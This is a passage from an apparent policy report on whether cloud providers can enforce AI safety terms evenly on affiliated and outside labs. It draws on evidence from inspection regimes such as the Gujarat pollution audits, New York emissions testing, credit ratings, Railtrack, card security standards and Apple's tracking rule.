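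Habryka did not report that anyone at a cloud had tried to steal Claude. A company caught doing so would risk prosecution and the loss of every other customer's trust, and confidential computing can make theft harder even for someone who controls the data center. These are reasons to think theft is unlikely, but they don't determine what the standard promised.

The dispute concerns the terms that a lab sets for its clouds, so it does not show a cloud being lenient with a lab, but it does suggest a comparison. Google guards Gemini's weights from its own employees and also holds copies of Claude's weights. If it restricted staff access to Gemini's weights more tightly than to Claude's, it would be favoring its own lab under the same security duty. An auditor who could inspect both systems could check this, but no such audit is public.

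### SpaceXAI and Meta on their own machines

SpaceXAI and Meta mostly train on their own companies' machines, so neither lab needs an outside cloud's permission for that work. Their record therefore cannot show whether clouds favour their own labs, but it does show who can enforce a lab's safety rules when there is no outside provider. Each lab wrote its own safety framework, and only its own managers or a government could stop a training run for breaking it.

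Both companies also have cloud deals that could one day provide evidence. SpaceX rents capacity to Anthropic, so any safety terms it sets for Anthropic could be compared with its rules for Grok. The terms made public so far cover payment, duration and notice. Meta rents capacity from Google, which could in principle hold Meta's models and Gemini to the same conditions.

### How the cases divide

The table sorts the documented cases by how the cloud or its parent company behaved. It leaves out the dispute over Anthropic's standard because no cloud applied a term to two labs in that case.

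| Case | Affiliated lab | Outside lab | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 in India | Microsoft reportedly skipped the joint board's review | No similar board | Leniency, with no outsider to compare |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google offered a preview before publishing the model card | Requirement unknown | Possible leniency, with no outsider to compare |
| Azure's content filters | Applied to OpenAI's models | On by default for Llama 2 | Equal treatment |
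| Azure's safety ranking | Same tests | Same tests | Equal treatment, but only as information for buyers |
| Grok 4 | GPT-5 tested and released at once | Grok 4 tested and restricted | Stricter with the outsider, for a stated safety reason |
| Microsoft's, Google's and Amazon's frameworks | Evaluation before release | None in the published terms for renters | Stricter with their own labs, on paper |

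There are two possible cases of leniency, two of equal treatment and one of stricter treatment of an outsider. Three companies also have stricter written rules for their own models. In none of these cases did a cloud enforce a condition on renting compute against one lab and waive it for another.

These numbers are too small and uneven to show how clouds usually behave, and they probably understate leniency. When a cloud restricts a model, the developer may complain and customers notice it is missing. If the cloud waives a requirement instead, both companies are satisfied and have no reason to tell anyone. The India test became public because users reported strange conversations and people who knew about the missing approval talked to journalists.

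The evidence is thin partly because the contracts are secret. CoreWeave's published policy does not reveal OpenAI's exemption from suspension, and integrated clouds may have granted similar exemptions. Google Cloud's agreements would be especially informative because its customers include Anthropic, which Alphabet partly owns, as well as OpenAI and Meta.

Publishing every contract would still not reveal Google's internal decisions about Gemini. Most published contracts contain no safety terms for AI developers, and the unpublished ones might not either. A cloud without such terms could not have enforced them unevenly.

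## Do private inspectors stay strict with the firms that pay them?

A cloud provider without an AI lab has no in-house developer to favour, but it earns money from the developers it would police. Many private inspectors are also paid by the firms they inspect. In the Indian state of Gujarat, pollution auditors became far more truthful once the factories they inspected stopped choosing and paying them. In New York, garages that test car emissions passed slightly more cars when they had more competitors nearby. Researchers disagree about whether competition also made credit ratings more generous.

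### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered factories with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly environmental audit to the state regulator. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor, usually a private firm, which was supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in the factory's waste water and smoke. Auditors needed a certificate from the regulator, could lose it for filing false reports, and could audit the same factory for no more than three years in a row.

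Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment. It covered 473 factories, mostly textile plants, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers picked about half of them at random for a new system that differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers, not the factory, chose the auditor, and did so at random.
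- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), whatever the report said.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random fifth of the auditors' readings.
- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeats more closely earned more.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of the other factories, which had kept the old system. They found that 29 percent of the auditors' readings falsely showed pollution within the legal limit. Auditors had reported that only 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59 percent did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but measuring everything properly at a textile plant cost roughly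 40,000, so some auditors had probably not taken all the samples.

Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent, to around 5 percent of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at factories in the new system, so the improvement did not come just from more honest firms joining the experiment.

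The factories in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the old system. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) At factories whose waste water received no further treatment, a drop of that size in one common measure of organic waste would be about 43 milligrams per litre, compared with a legal limit of 30. A few extremely dirty factories in the old system account for part of the difference, which shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers cap the highest readings.

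The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points from 57 percent, which could be due to chance. The dirtiest factories made most of the cuts in pollution, probably because of how the regulator enforced the limit. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10 percent of cases when a factory was less than 50 percent over the limit, but in more than 70 percent when the reading was over ten times the limit. Accurate reports seem to have changed what factories did only where a severe penalty was likely.

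Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they could not say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay mattered, but there was no comparison group for that change alone. Two years may also be too short for auditors and the colleges checking them to start colluding. The regulator was unusually willing, too. It approved the changes and was part of the study team, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*. The researchers raised the money for the central fund themselves, so the experiment does not show whether an industry would agree to pay for one.

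### Emissions tests in New York

The Gujarat experiment changed who paid the inspector. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) studied what happens when customers keep paying and inspectors have to compete for them. It analysed 28 million car emissions tests that 11,423 licensed stations in New York State carried out between 2007 and 2010.

New York fixed the price of a test at about $27 in and around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so stations could not compete on price. Most were garages that made their money mainly from servicing and repairs. Drivers whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to return to the same station the following year. Just before the test, a mechanic could help a car pass by erasing the fault codes stored in its computer.

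On average, 93 percent of cars passed. Each additional station within 0.2 miles, about two city blocks, was associated with an increase of 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points in a station's pass rate, or roughly one extra pass for every 100 cars that would otherwise fail. The first competitor appeared to have about three times the average effect. Bennett and colleagues estimated that local competition led to at least 39,000 extra passes over the four years.

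The researchers adjusted for each car's make, model, age, mileage and area, because stations in crowded areas might test cleaner cars. They still could not prove that competition caused the higher pass rates, because stations choose where to open. But three further comparisons were consistent with stations trying to keep customers.

The strongest comparison uses a change in the testing rules. A car built before 2001 could pass with two of its computer's self-checks incomplete, but a newer car could have only one, which made it harder to pass by erasing fault codes. Older cars passed more often when the inspector had more competitors, but the pass rate for newer cars was almost the same regardless of competition.

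Owners of luxury cars were less likely to switch stations, and competition had no clear effect on those cars' pass rates. New stations, which had few regular customers, responded about four times as strongly to each nearby competitor as established ones did. With no competitors nearby, though, new stations were slightly stricter than established ones.

The study also included 442 stations that tested only their owners' vehicles. The owners included police departments, universities and electricity companies. These stations had no outside customers to lose, and their pass rates did not rise when other stations were nearby. Even with no other station in the area, their pass rate was about 4 percentage points lower than that of public stations, after the same adjustments.

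These in-house stations resemble an integrated cloud checking its own lab, so their strictness suggests that in-house inspectors aren't always the most lenient. But a police department gains little by passing a polluting van, while Alphabet might gain a great deal by releasing Gemini a month earlier. The vans may also have been in worse condition than private cars with the same mileage.

### Credit ratings after Fitch's growth

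Credit rating agencies grade how likely a company is to repay its debts, and the company usually pays for the grade. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) long dominated the market. A third agency, Fitch, grew quickly through mergers and new business. Its share of corporate bond ratings in a typical industry rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007.

*How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) used differences in Fitch's growth across industries to study how its two older rivals responded between 1995 and 2006. Their ratings were higher where Fitch's share was higher. An increase of 14 percentage points in Fitch's share was associated with a rating one step higher, such as A instead of A-, for about one company in five. When Becker and Milbourn compared each company only with itself over time, the estimate fell to about one in nine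 and became less certain.

The ratings also became less informative. They had a weaker connection with the interest rates that investors demanded, and S&P's ratings became worse at predicting which companies would fail to pay. Where Fitch had a small share, companies that S&P rated as speculative were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated as safer, "investment grade" borrowers. Where Fitch had a large share, they were only 2.2 times as likely. (Small and large here mean the 25th and 75th percentiles of Fitch's market share.)

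Becker and Milbourn think the most likely explanation is that a rating agency protects its reputation because it expects high profits later. A new competitor reduces those profits, so accuracy becomes less valuable to the agency. Investors are also slow to discover an inaccurate rating, because a company may take many years to default.

Fitch did not grow at random, so something else might explain the pattern. Becker and Milbourn found no sign that it grew faster in industries that were borrowing more or earning higher profits, and other financial data did not become worse at predicting default where Fitch was strong. But *A Reexamination of the Effect of Fitch's Market Share on Credit Ratings* (Bae, Kang and Wang, 2015) controlled for unobserved differences between industries, found no relationship between Fitch's share and rating levels, and concluded that competition had not inflated ratings.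 This result weakens the case that Fitch's growth caused the upgrades, but it does not by itself explain why S&P's ratings predicted default less well.

Research on government debt is also mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, which covers 2000 to 2016, reports that S&P's and Moody's ratings were higher after Fitch gained market share but lower after a smaller agency, DBRS, did. DBRS seems to have been fairly lenient as it tried to grow, and pressure from regulators made agencies less tempted to inflate ratings to win business. The effect of competition may therefore depend on who the new competitor is and how closely regulators watch.

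In other settings, competition seems to improve conduct. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (2023) summarises a study which found that companies facing more competition tended to spend more on safety and have fewer injuries. Companies that misbehaved did worse afterwards only if they faced competitive pressure. The New York results may differ because a driver with a polluting car wants a lenient test, whereas customers may leave a company that mistreats people.

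AI developers are more like the driver if they see safety terms mainly as a cost and a delay. But they would have a commercial reason to choose a strictly supervised cloud if the businesses that buy AI services insisted on it.

### Applying the Gujarat changes to AI

The Gujarat auditors and the rating agencies were separate from the companies they judged. The auditors still wrote false reports because they depended on the factories for payment. A law that separated clouds from labs would change who owns the clouds, but each cloud would still rely on developers' fees, and some neutral clouds rely on only one or two large customers.

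The evaluation clause at the start of this report requires "an independent evaluator" but does not specify who hires it. If the developer hires the evaluator, the arrangement is close to Gujarat's old system. The table shows how the four changes might work for the evaluator and the cloud provider.

| Change in Gujarat | For the evaluator of a model | For the cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else assigns the inspector | A public or industry body draws a name from an approved list | The developer still picks its cloud, but the same body could assign an auditor to the cloud |
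| A central fund pays a fixed fee | All large developers pay into the fund | The fund pays for the auditor, but developers still pay for the compute |
| Another inspector repeats some checks | A second team reruns some of the tests | The auditor compares the cloud's reports with its bills and network logs |
| Accurate inspectors earn more | The evaluator earns a bonus when the second team gets the same results | The cloud pays a penalty for a breach that it saw and did not report |

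Assigning developers to clouds at random would not make sense, because each developer needs a cloud with enough of the right chips. The changes made in Gujarat therefore suit evaluators much better than clouds.

A developer also has to give an evaluator secure access and teach it how its systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assigning an auditor for more than a year may be better when the auditor needs time to learn about a client. Longer assignments would save money, but the evaluator and the developer would get to know each other better, which makes leniency more likely.

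### Few developers and rare harms

Gujarat had hundreds of factories, enough for random checks to reveal which auditors were inaccurate. If five frontier developers each released four models a year, there would be only 20 evaluations, and repeating a fifth of them would give four repeats, too few to judge several evaluators fairly. Repeating all 20 would make more sense. Random assignment would also be less effective, because with three qualified evaluators, a developer would get the same one as last time in a third of cases.

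Duflo and colleagues note that inspectors in concentrated markets have more reason to protect their reputations, so having few evaluators might help. But they add that even very concentrated markets in the United States have not kept reporting reliably accurate without a regulator.

The kind of errors that remained in Gujarat would also matter more for AI, because a single unsafe model might do enormous damage, while one false pollution reading may hide some extra waste from one factory. If one AI evaluation in 20 were falsely reassuring, about the same rate as for pollution readings under the new system, one of the 20 models a year would wrongly pass.

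An AI evaluator's answer is also harder to check. In Gujarat, a college could check a reading by measuring the same pipe again, typically within ten days. A second AI team can rerun a test, but if the test misses a dangerous ability, both teams will get the same wrong answer.

Experience would correct lenient inspectors only slowly. If a developer with strict checks has a 1 percent chance of a major incident each year, and one with weak checks has a 2 percent chance, their chances of going ten years without one are about 90 percent and 82 percent. A cloud provider or evaluator could therefore be lenient for a decade and still appear to have been right. Rating agencies face the same problem with defaults, but they have thousands of companies to learn from.

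### Judging a developer and selling it compute

The New York garages resemble cloud providers more closely than the Gujarat auditors do, because the garages sold something worth far more than the inspection. Bennett and colleagues cite an estimate that a four-wheel-drive car from 2006 needed more than $2,200 of service and repairs a year. Fixing the price of the test at $11 or $27 still left garages with a reason to please drivers who might bring them that business.

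A fund that paid cloud providers for their checks would have the same weakness, because no realistic inspection fee could make up for losing the customer. OpenAI's contracts with CoreWeave, for example, are worth up to $22.4 billion. If the fund paid CoreWeave a hypothetical $20 million to check OpenAI, the fee would be less than a thousandth of that amount.

Competition may also put more pressure on a cloud than it did on the rating agencies. S&P and Moody's rated nearly every American corporate bond, even if the issuer refused to pay, so a company could not avoid a poor grade by going elsewhere. But a developer can eventually move its work to a more lenient cloud. Many neutral clouds are young companies trying to win customers, like the new stations that responded most strongly to competition in New York.

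A breakup could increase this pressure. The cloud would no longer have a sister company to protect, but it would have a new reason to please the lab, which could threaten to leave. The New York figures suggest that each extra competitor has a small effect, but the state's garages had thousands of customers who each paid a little, and no single driver could have put a garage out of business by leaving.

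The results for newer cars in New York suggest that writing terms that leave the inspector little discretion would be a partial remedy. Rules that rely on records, such as a log of network connections, should withstand competition between cloud providers better than rules that rely on opinions, but they cover only part of what makes a model safe.

Another remedy is to take the decision away from the cloud. In the year before the Gujarat experiment, about 10 percent of the factories lost their electricity or another utility at least once because of a regulator's order. The regulator judged the pollution, so the electricity company did not have to decide whether a good customer deserved another chance. A cloud could play the same role for AI. An evaluator whom the developer neither chose nor paid would report to a public body, which would decide whether the cloud had to cut off the developer's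 compute.

Under this arrangement, the cloud's neutrality would matter less because an integrated cloud would receive the same orders. But the arrangement would need a law and a capable regulator, and an integrated company would still have to obey an order against its own lab, including one covering machines it didn't rent out.

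## How have rail, card and app-store operators enforced rules on their users?

From 1994 to 2000, the company that owned Britain's railway tracks had to approve the safety plans of the companies that ran trains on them. It ran no trains, but the government still gave the job to a public regulator after a fatal crash. Visa, Mastercard and other card brands hold shops to a common security standard through the shops' banks, though many shops fall short of it even after passing an inspection. Apple makes other developers' apps ask users for permission before tracking them, and the French and Italian competition authorities have fined Apple over how it applied the rule.

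### How Railtrack approved train operators

Britain split up its state railway, British Rail, in the mid-1990s. A new company, Railtrack, took over the tracks and signals, while separate companies ran the trains and paid Railtrack for access. Railtrack resembled a cloud provider without an AI lab, because its customers could not operate without it and it did not compete with them.

*The Railways (Safety Case) Regulations 1994* required every train operator to have a safety case, a documented argument that its operations were safe. Approval worked as a chain:

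1. Railtrack wrote a safety case for its own tracks and signals, which the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), a public regulator, had to accept.
2. Each train operator wrote its own safety case and agreed in writing to follow Railtrack's reasonable requests on safety.
3. Railtrack had to accept the operator's safety case at least 28 days before the trains began to run.
4. Railtrack recorded how it had checked the document and sent HSE a copy.
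5. The operator had to follow the procedures it had described, and could face criminal prosecution if it did not.

Operators also had to review their safety cases at least every three years and get Railtrack's agreement to any important change that affected its safety duties. AI developers update their models far more often, so a similar scheme for AI would need a much faster way to approve changes.

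If Railtrack refused an operator's safety case, it had to give reasons, and the operator then had 28 days to take the case to a government minister, who could accept it instead. An unreasonable delay counted as a refusal, so Railtrack could not block an operator by failing to answer. A developer that a cloud provider rejected under a private contract would normally have no such appeal.

The regulations required Railtrack to be satisfied only with the procedures that affected its own safety duties, while HSE had to be satisfied with the whole case for health and safety. A cloud provider with a test like Railtrack's would check whether a developer's software could expose the provider's network to attack, but it might have no duty to ask whether the developer's model could help someone build a weapon.

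If a company controlled a stretch of track and ran its own trains on it, the regulations required HSE, not the company, to accept the safety case for those trains. Under an equivalent rule for AI, Google Cloud could approve outside developers' safety documents, but a public body would have to approve Gemini's. This would remove the most obvious opportunity for favouritism without forcing Alphabet to sell anything.

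A train operator that ran trains on several companies' tracks needed each company's acceptance. Similarly, a developer that trained on one cloud and served users from another would need approval from both. But a developer can often choose where to train a model, whereas a train operator could not choose a more lenient owner for the line from London to Bristol.

### The Ladbroke Grove crash and the Cullen inquiry

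On 5 October 1999, a commuter train run by Thames Trains passed a red signal at Ladbroke Grove in west London and hit a high-speed train. The collision killed 31 people and injured more than 400, according to Turner (2024), writing for Britain's rail regulator. The government appointed a judge, Lord Cullen, to hold a public inquiry.

Cullen's first report, published in 2001, blamed both Railtrack, which owned the track, and the train operator. Railway Gazette reported that low bridges hid the signals from drivers and that equipment for electric trains, installed in 1995, had made the view worse. Because the line curved, drivers had to count across a row of signals to find the one for their track. In February 1998, a high-speed train had stopped just short of hitting another train in identical circumstances at the same signal, SN109. Cullen found a "lamentable failure" by Railtrack to respond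 to the recommendations that followed this incident and an earlier collision at nearby Royal Oak.

The Independent reported that Thames Trains had also failed to carry out all the Royal Oak recommendations. Cullen thought better-trained signallers might have been able to send an emergency message in time to stop the Thames train before it blocked the other train's path. This was another failure by Railtrack, which employed the signallers and also approved everyone else's safety.

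Railtrack inspected train operators' safety, but its own equipment could endanger their trains. An operator worried about signal SN109 had to complain to Railtrack, which also decided whether that operator's trains could run. A cloud provider would be in a similar position if a flaw in its own systems let a thief copy a developer's model weights.

Critics also saw a conflict between safety and profit at Railtrack. Railtrack had no train company to favour, but it earned most of its income from train operators and lost money when it closed a line for repairs. Within days of the crash, the government said it intended to take away Railtrack's leading role in safety.

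New regulations moved the final decision on operators' safety cases to HSE at the end of 2000, though Railtrack could still give its opinion. Later rules required HSE to explain any disagreement with the track owner's recommendation, so the process still drew on the owner's knowledge of the line.

Cullen published his second report, on how Britain regulated rail safety, in September 2001, after this change. He recommended that an independent body set the industry's safety standards, which a subsidiary of Railtrack's parent company then did. The government immediately accepted all 74 of his recommendations, according to Railway Gazette's *Safety regulation to be expanded*. The Rail Safety and Standards Board followed in 2003 and an accident investigation branch in 2005. Turner describes the result as dividing the work into setting standards, investigating accidents and regulating companies.

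ORR, the rail regulator, explains that new rules replaced the safety case regulations in 2006. Since then, the regulator itself has certified train operators and authorised the track owner, Network Rail, which took over from Railtrack in 2002. Network Rail has to run the tracks so that any certified operator can work safely, but it does not decide who gets a certificate.

Railtrack is the best precedent for a separated supplier enforcing safety, and Britain abandoned the arrangement after less than seven years. That counts against giving a neutral cloud the final say on whether a developer is safe. It is weaker evidence that a neutral cloud would be lenient, because Cullen criticised Railtrack most harshly for problems with its own signals, not for approving an unsafe operator for its fees. Public supervision had not prevented the crash either. HSE had accepted Railtrack's safety case, and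 its rail inspectors had not made Railtrack fix signal SN109.

### How the card security standard binds shops

Visa, Mastercard, American Express, Discover and JCB run a council that sets the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard. Its 12 main requirements cover matters such as network security, access to data and regular testing (Rahaman, Wang and Yao, 2020, *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*). The standard applies to every organisation that stores, processes or transmits card data, from a small online shop to a bank.

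Card brands enforce the standard on shops through banks. To issue cards or receive card payments, a bank has to prove to the brands that it meets the standard. It must also require the shops it serves to meet it, and a shop that doesn't can lose the account through which it takes card payments. Every bank passes on the same requirements, so a shop can't escape them by changing banks. However, each bank and brand runs its own compliance programme, so one may be stricter than another in practice.

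A shop's duties depend on how many card transactions it handles. All shops must fill in a questionnaire about their security, and online shops must also pass regular remote scans by an approved company. Shops with more than 6 million transactions a year also need an approved assessor to inspect their systems on site. Those with between 1 million and 6 million may need this inspection, and smaller ones don't. Compute thresholds would sort AI developers in a similar way.

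The card brands can fine a bank whose customer breaks the standard, and the bank's contract usually passes the cost to the shop. In 2005, Visa and American Express went further, announcing that they would stop letting the payment processor CardSystems handle their cards after thieves gained access to about 40 million card accounts there. The retailer Target also lost the details of 40 million cards in 2013, but it kept accepting cards. Target was much harder to replace than CardSystems, so the difference may reflect the size of the customer. A cloud provider might likewise be less willing to cut off a large AI developer than a small one.

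### Does the card standard work?

Rahaman and colleagues tested the remote scans by building an online shop, BuggyCart, with 35 kinds of security flaw, 29 of which a scanner could in principle detect from outside. They bought inspections from six scanning services that charged between $250 and $2,995 a year. All six certified the shop while it still had major flaws, such as sending sensitive information without encryption. Some scanners found a flaw that should have meant automatic failure and issued a certificate anyway.

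None of the approved scanning companies detected three common weaknesses in web applications, including one that lets an attacker send commands to a shop's database. Four general-purpose scanners unrelated to card certification also missed most of the flaws those companies had missed, so part of the problem was technical. But technical limits would not explain why a company passed a shop after finding a serious flaw. The reason may be that shops buy the scans themselves, much as Gujarat's factories once hired their own auditors.

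Rahaman and colleagues also checked 1,203 real shopping websites and found that 86 percent had at least one violation that should have disqualified them. They used only light tests to avoid disrupting the sites, so they could not look for every kind of flaw.

On-site audits seem to bring only temporary improvements. Verizon, a telecoms company that assesses businesses against the standard, called a pass a "snapshot" of the day of the assessment. It also checks some businesses partway through the year, and the share that failed this interim check fell from 92.5 percent in 2013 to 80 percent in its 2015 report, according to Digital Transactions. Information Security Buzz reported that the share passing rose to 55.4 percent in 2016, but Verizon's *Only 1 in 4 global organizations keep cardholder payment data secure* (2020) reported 27.9 percent.

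Verizon's *2024 Payment Security Report* (2024) found that fewer than half of organisations kept up a sustainable security programme while one version of the card security standard was in force, from 2019 to March 2024. Some companies attended to their controls only as the yearly assessment approached. Verizon sells help with compliance, so it benefits if companies think lapses are common, and its figures cover companies it assessed rather than a random sample. The findings still suggest that a yearly audit of how a developer protects its model weights would reveal little about its security during the rest of the year.

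The evidence on whether compliance prevents theft is less clear. Target's assessors had marked it as compliant before its breach, but Verizon reported in 2017 that no company whose card breach it had investigated was fully compliant at the time of the theft. Both can be true if companies let their security slip after passing. If half of all companies were non-compliant and the standard gave no protection, five breached companies would all be non-compliant about one time in 32. A long run of breached companies that were all non-compliant would therefore be good evidence that compliance helps, except that investigators look much harder for faults after a theft than assessors do before one.

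### Card networks and lawful sales

The card brands also set rules about what shops may sell. In July 2025 Steam, the largest online shop for PC games, banned "certain kinds of adult content" and attributed the change to payment processors and financial institutions, according to 404 Media's *Steam Bends to Payment Processors on Porn Games*. 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* reports critics' objection that payment companies now influence which lawful games people can buy.

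In *Clarifying recent headlines on gaming content* (2025), Mastercard denied that it had evaluated any game or required any restriction. It said it allowed all lawful purchases and only expected merchants to prevent unlawful ones. Valve, which owns Steam, replied that payment processors had cited Mastercard's Rule 5.12.7. According to Spilled's *Valve reveals payment processors used Mastercard rules to force Steam content restrictions*, the rule allows Mastercard to block sales of legal content that it considers offensive or bad for its brand.

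Mastercard and Valve may both have described their dealings accurately. Mastercard could have written a broad rule without ever mentioning a particular game, and a processor that feared a penalty could have told Steam to remove some games. A developer whose game was removed would then have no obvious place to complain, since each company could say another was responsible. An AI developer could face the same difficulty if Nvidia required clouds to enforce vague safety terms and a cautious cloud refused a model that Nvidia had never considered.

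Payment companies have already used this power against an AI business. 404 Media reports that they marginalized Civitai, a site that hosts image-generating models. People had used some of its models to create sexual images of real people without their consent. Many people who object to the Steam ban would approve of this decision, but both relied on the same private power over lawful and unlawful trade.

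Merchants have few alternatives to the big card networks. The UK Payment Systems Regulator's *Market review of card scheme and processing fees* (2026) repeats its earlier finding that Visa and Mastercard face too little competition for the business of merchants' banks. Strong competition would make it easier for shops to avoid unfair rules, but also easier to avoid the security standard.

The chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has written to Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and Stripe about companies that deny service over customers' political or religious views. The FTC warned that cutting off customers may break the law if it conflicts with a company's terms or a customer's reasonable expectations. The letters did not mention games. PC Gamer's *Remember when Mastercard pressured Steam to remove a bunch of NSFW games?* notes that a related proposal to stop bank regulators from considering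 "reputation risk" would still let financial companies make their own business decisions about customers.

Clear terms published in advance would reduce the risk of arbitrary refusals, because customers would know what to expect. A clause requiring a particular evaluation would carry less of this risk than one letting a cloud provider reject any model it considered harmful to its reputation.

### Apple's rule on tracking

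Apple controls the iPhone's operating system and its App Store, and it also sells apps and advertising. In April 2021 it introduced App Tracking Transparency, which requires an app to ask the user's permission before it combines data with other companies' data for advertising. If the user agrees, the app gets access to a code that identifies the device across different companies' apps. In a letter before the launch, Apple (2020) said the change "empowers consumers — not Apple".

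Apple enforces part of its App Tracking Transparency rule automatically, because the phone withholds its advertising identifier unless the user agrees. Apple relies on developers to respect a refusal in other ways, such as by not tracking the user with another method. Neowin's *Apple continues antitrust battle in Germany over App Tracking Transparency* notes that Apple may remove apps from the App Store if they break the rule.

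The rule had a large effect at first. Reportedly, 11 to 15 percent of users agreed to tracking after the launch, though a later industry estimate put the average at 38 percent in early 2026, according to PPC Land's *Apple faces four month deadline to redesign ATT prompt in Germany* (2026). Advertisers and app publishers had complained to the French competition authority in October 2020, before the rule took effect. The authority refused to suspend the rule but continued to investigate.

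On 31 March 2025 the Autorité de la concurrence, France's competition authority, announced a fine of 150 million euros for Apple's conduct from April 2021 to July 2023. In *Targeted advertising*, the authority accepted Apple's aim of protecting privacy but found that how Apple carried out its tracking rule was neither necessary nor proportionate. Apple's pop-up did not meet the requirements of French privacy law, so publishers also had to show their own. Users had to agree twice to allow tracking but needed to refuse only once to block it.

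Apple treated itself differently from outside publishers. At first it did not ask users of its own apps for consent, and France's data protection authority fined it for this. It later introduced a single pop-up for its own advertising, while outside publishers still had to obtain consent twice. The competition authority found that the rule harmed small publishers most, because they depended on other companies' data, while Apple, Meta and Google had plenty of their own. The data protection authority thought small changes to the pop-up would remove the extra burden without weakening users' protection.

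The Italian Competition Authority (2025) reached a similar conclusion in December 2025 and fined Apple 98.6 million euros. It found that Apple had imposed the terms unilaterally and that developers should have been able to get consent in a single step.

### Apple's defence and the German settlement

Apple denied that it exempted itself. In a statement that 9to5Mac published in February 2025, it said the prompt was the same for all developers, including Apple. In another statement, which 9to5Mac reported that October, Apple argued that it held itself to a higher standard because it asked users whether they wanted personalised advertising at all. It added that it had designed services such as Siri, Maps and iMessage so that it could not link data between them.

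Much of the dispute is about what counts as tracking. The Bundeskartellamt (2025), Germany's competition authority, noted in a preliminary assessment that Apple's definition covered only the use of data across different companies, so Apple could combine data from its own App Store, user accounts and devices without this counting as tracking. The law article *Balancing privacy and platform power in the mobile ecosystem* argues that Apple limited some privacy risks but also redefined core ideas such as tracking.

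Apple could therefore apply identically worded rules to everyone and still burden mainly its competitors. An integrated cloud provider could do the same by writing safety terms that cover only "customers", which would exempt its parent company's own lab. Anyone checking for favouritism would have to examine whom each term covers as well as how often the provider waives it.

The German authority also objected to the design of the prompts. Users could see up to four consent screens in outside apps, but no more than two in Apple's own. Apple's wording encouraged people to accept its own advertising and refuse other companies' tracking. Andreas Mundt, the authority's president, said that Apple could demand more privacy than the law requires, but that its extra rules must not favor its own products.

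Apple settled the German case in August 2026 by agreeing to change the prompts, without a fine or a finding that it had broken the law. It will remove a warning hand symbol and the word "tracking", give publishers up to 4,000 characters to explain why they want the data, and let them combine the two consent requests into one. Apple has four months to make the changes, which will last seven years. An independent trustee will monitor them and handle disputes.

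PPC Land describes the settlement as binding only for users in Germany, but Inverardi, Ersen and Seythal (2026) report in *Apple to change app data consent rules, German regulator says* that the changes will apply in almost all EU countries. Apple still maintained that its original prompt was clear and effective, and said German data protection authorities agreed. Those authorities view the rule favourably but do not think privacy law requires it.

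ZAW (2026), a German advertising association that supported the complaint, welcomed the authority's view that Apple's rules had favoured its own advertising, but saw weaknesses in the outcome. Reuter (2026), in *Kartellamt verpflichtet Apple zu manipulativem Design*, objected instead that the settlement would weaken protection for users. The authority said it wanted people to make a free choice and was not trying to increase the number who accept.

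Reuter's objection applies to clouds too. If a neutrality rule required Google Cloud to treat outside developers as it treats Gemini, Google could comply by holding its own lab to a strict term or by dropping the term for everyone. A law meant to improve safety would need to set a minimum standard as well as require equal treatment.

Other cases over Apple's rule continue. Romania and Poland have open investigations, and Apple has appealed against the French fine. According to *Apple fined €150M over App Tracking Transparency*, the Paris appeal court had ruled on a procedural question by April 2026 but not on the merits. In *Apple Faces £2 Billion Legal Action* (2026), the law firm Hausfeld announced a claim in September that it is bringing for thousands of British app developers.

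### How the three operators compare with a cloud

| | Railtrack, 1994–2000 | Card brands | Apple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Ran no trains, but earned fees from those that did | Do not run the shops, but earn fees from card payments | Competes with the apps it regulates |
| Detection | Reviewed operators' safety cases | Questionnaires, remote scans and, for large shops, audits | The phone withholds the code, but Apple must find other tracking |
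| Power to exclude | Could refuse a safety case, subject to appeal | Can cut off banks and processors, while banks can drop shops | Can remove an app from its store |
| Public supervision | HSE approved Railtrack's own safety case and received copies of the others | Limited scrutiny of how the brands use their rules | Competition authorities intervened after the rule took effect |

Rail, card and app-store operators all had customers that could not easily leave. A train company had no other track to London, few shops could stop taking cards, and few app developers could give up the iPhone. A single cloud provider has less power over a large lab that already rents from its competitors. The card brands are a better model for several cloud providers acting together, because they compete with each other but enforce a common standard.

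Checks worked best where the operator controlled what it was restricting. Apple's phones can withhold a code from every app that lacks permission, just as a cloud provider can block a training cluster's connection to the internet. Safety cases and security certificates depended much more on people's judgement and on whether a company kept doing what it had promised.

Outside supervisors also differed widely in how quickly they corrected problems. A train operator could appeal to a minister within 28 days of a refusal, while the French authority took more than four years to decide the complaint against Apple. A developer wrongly denied compute for a training run could not wait four years, since its competitors would have released several new models by then.

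## Does the law allow uniform terms, and do they require a breakup?

Under American law, a cloud provider acting alone can impose almost any safety terms it likes on new customers. Providers that agree on terms with one another risk an antitrust claim, though they could probably defend a technical standard that independent experts wrote and each provider chose to adopt. Equal treatment does not require a breakup, since milder rules already limit how far banks and stock exchanges can favour companies under the same owner.

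### When can a common carrier refuse a customer?

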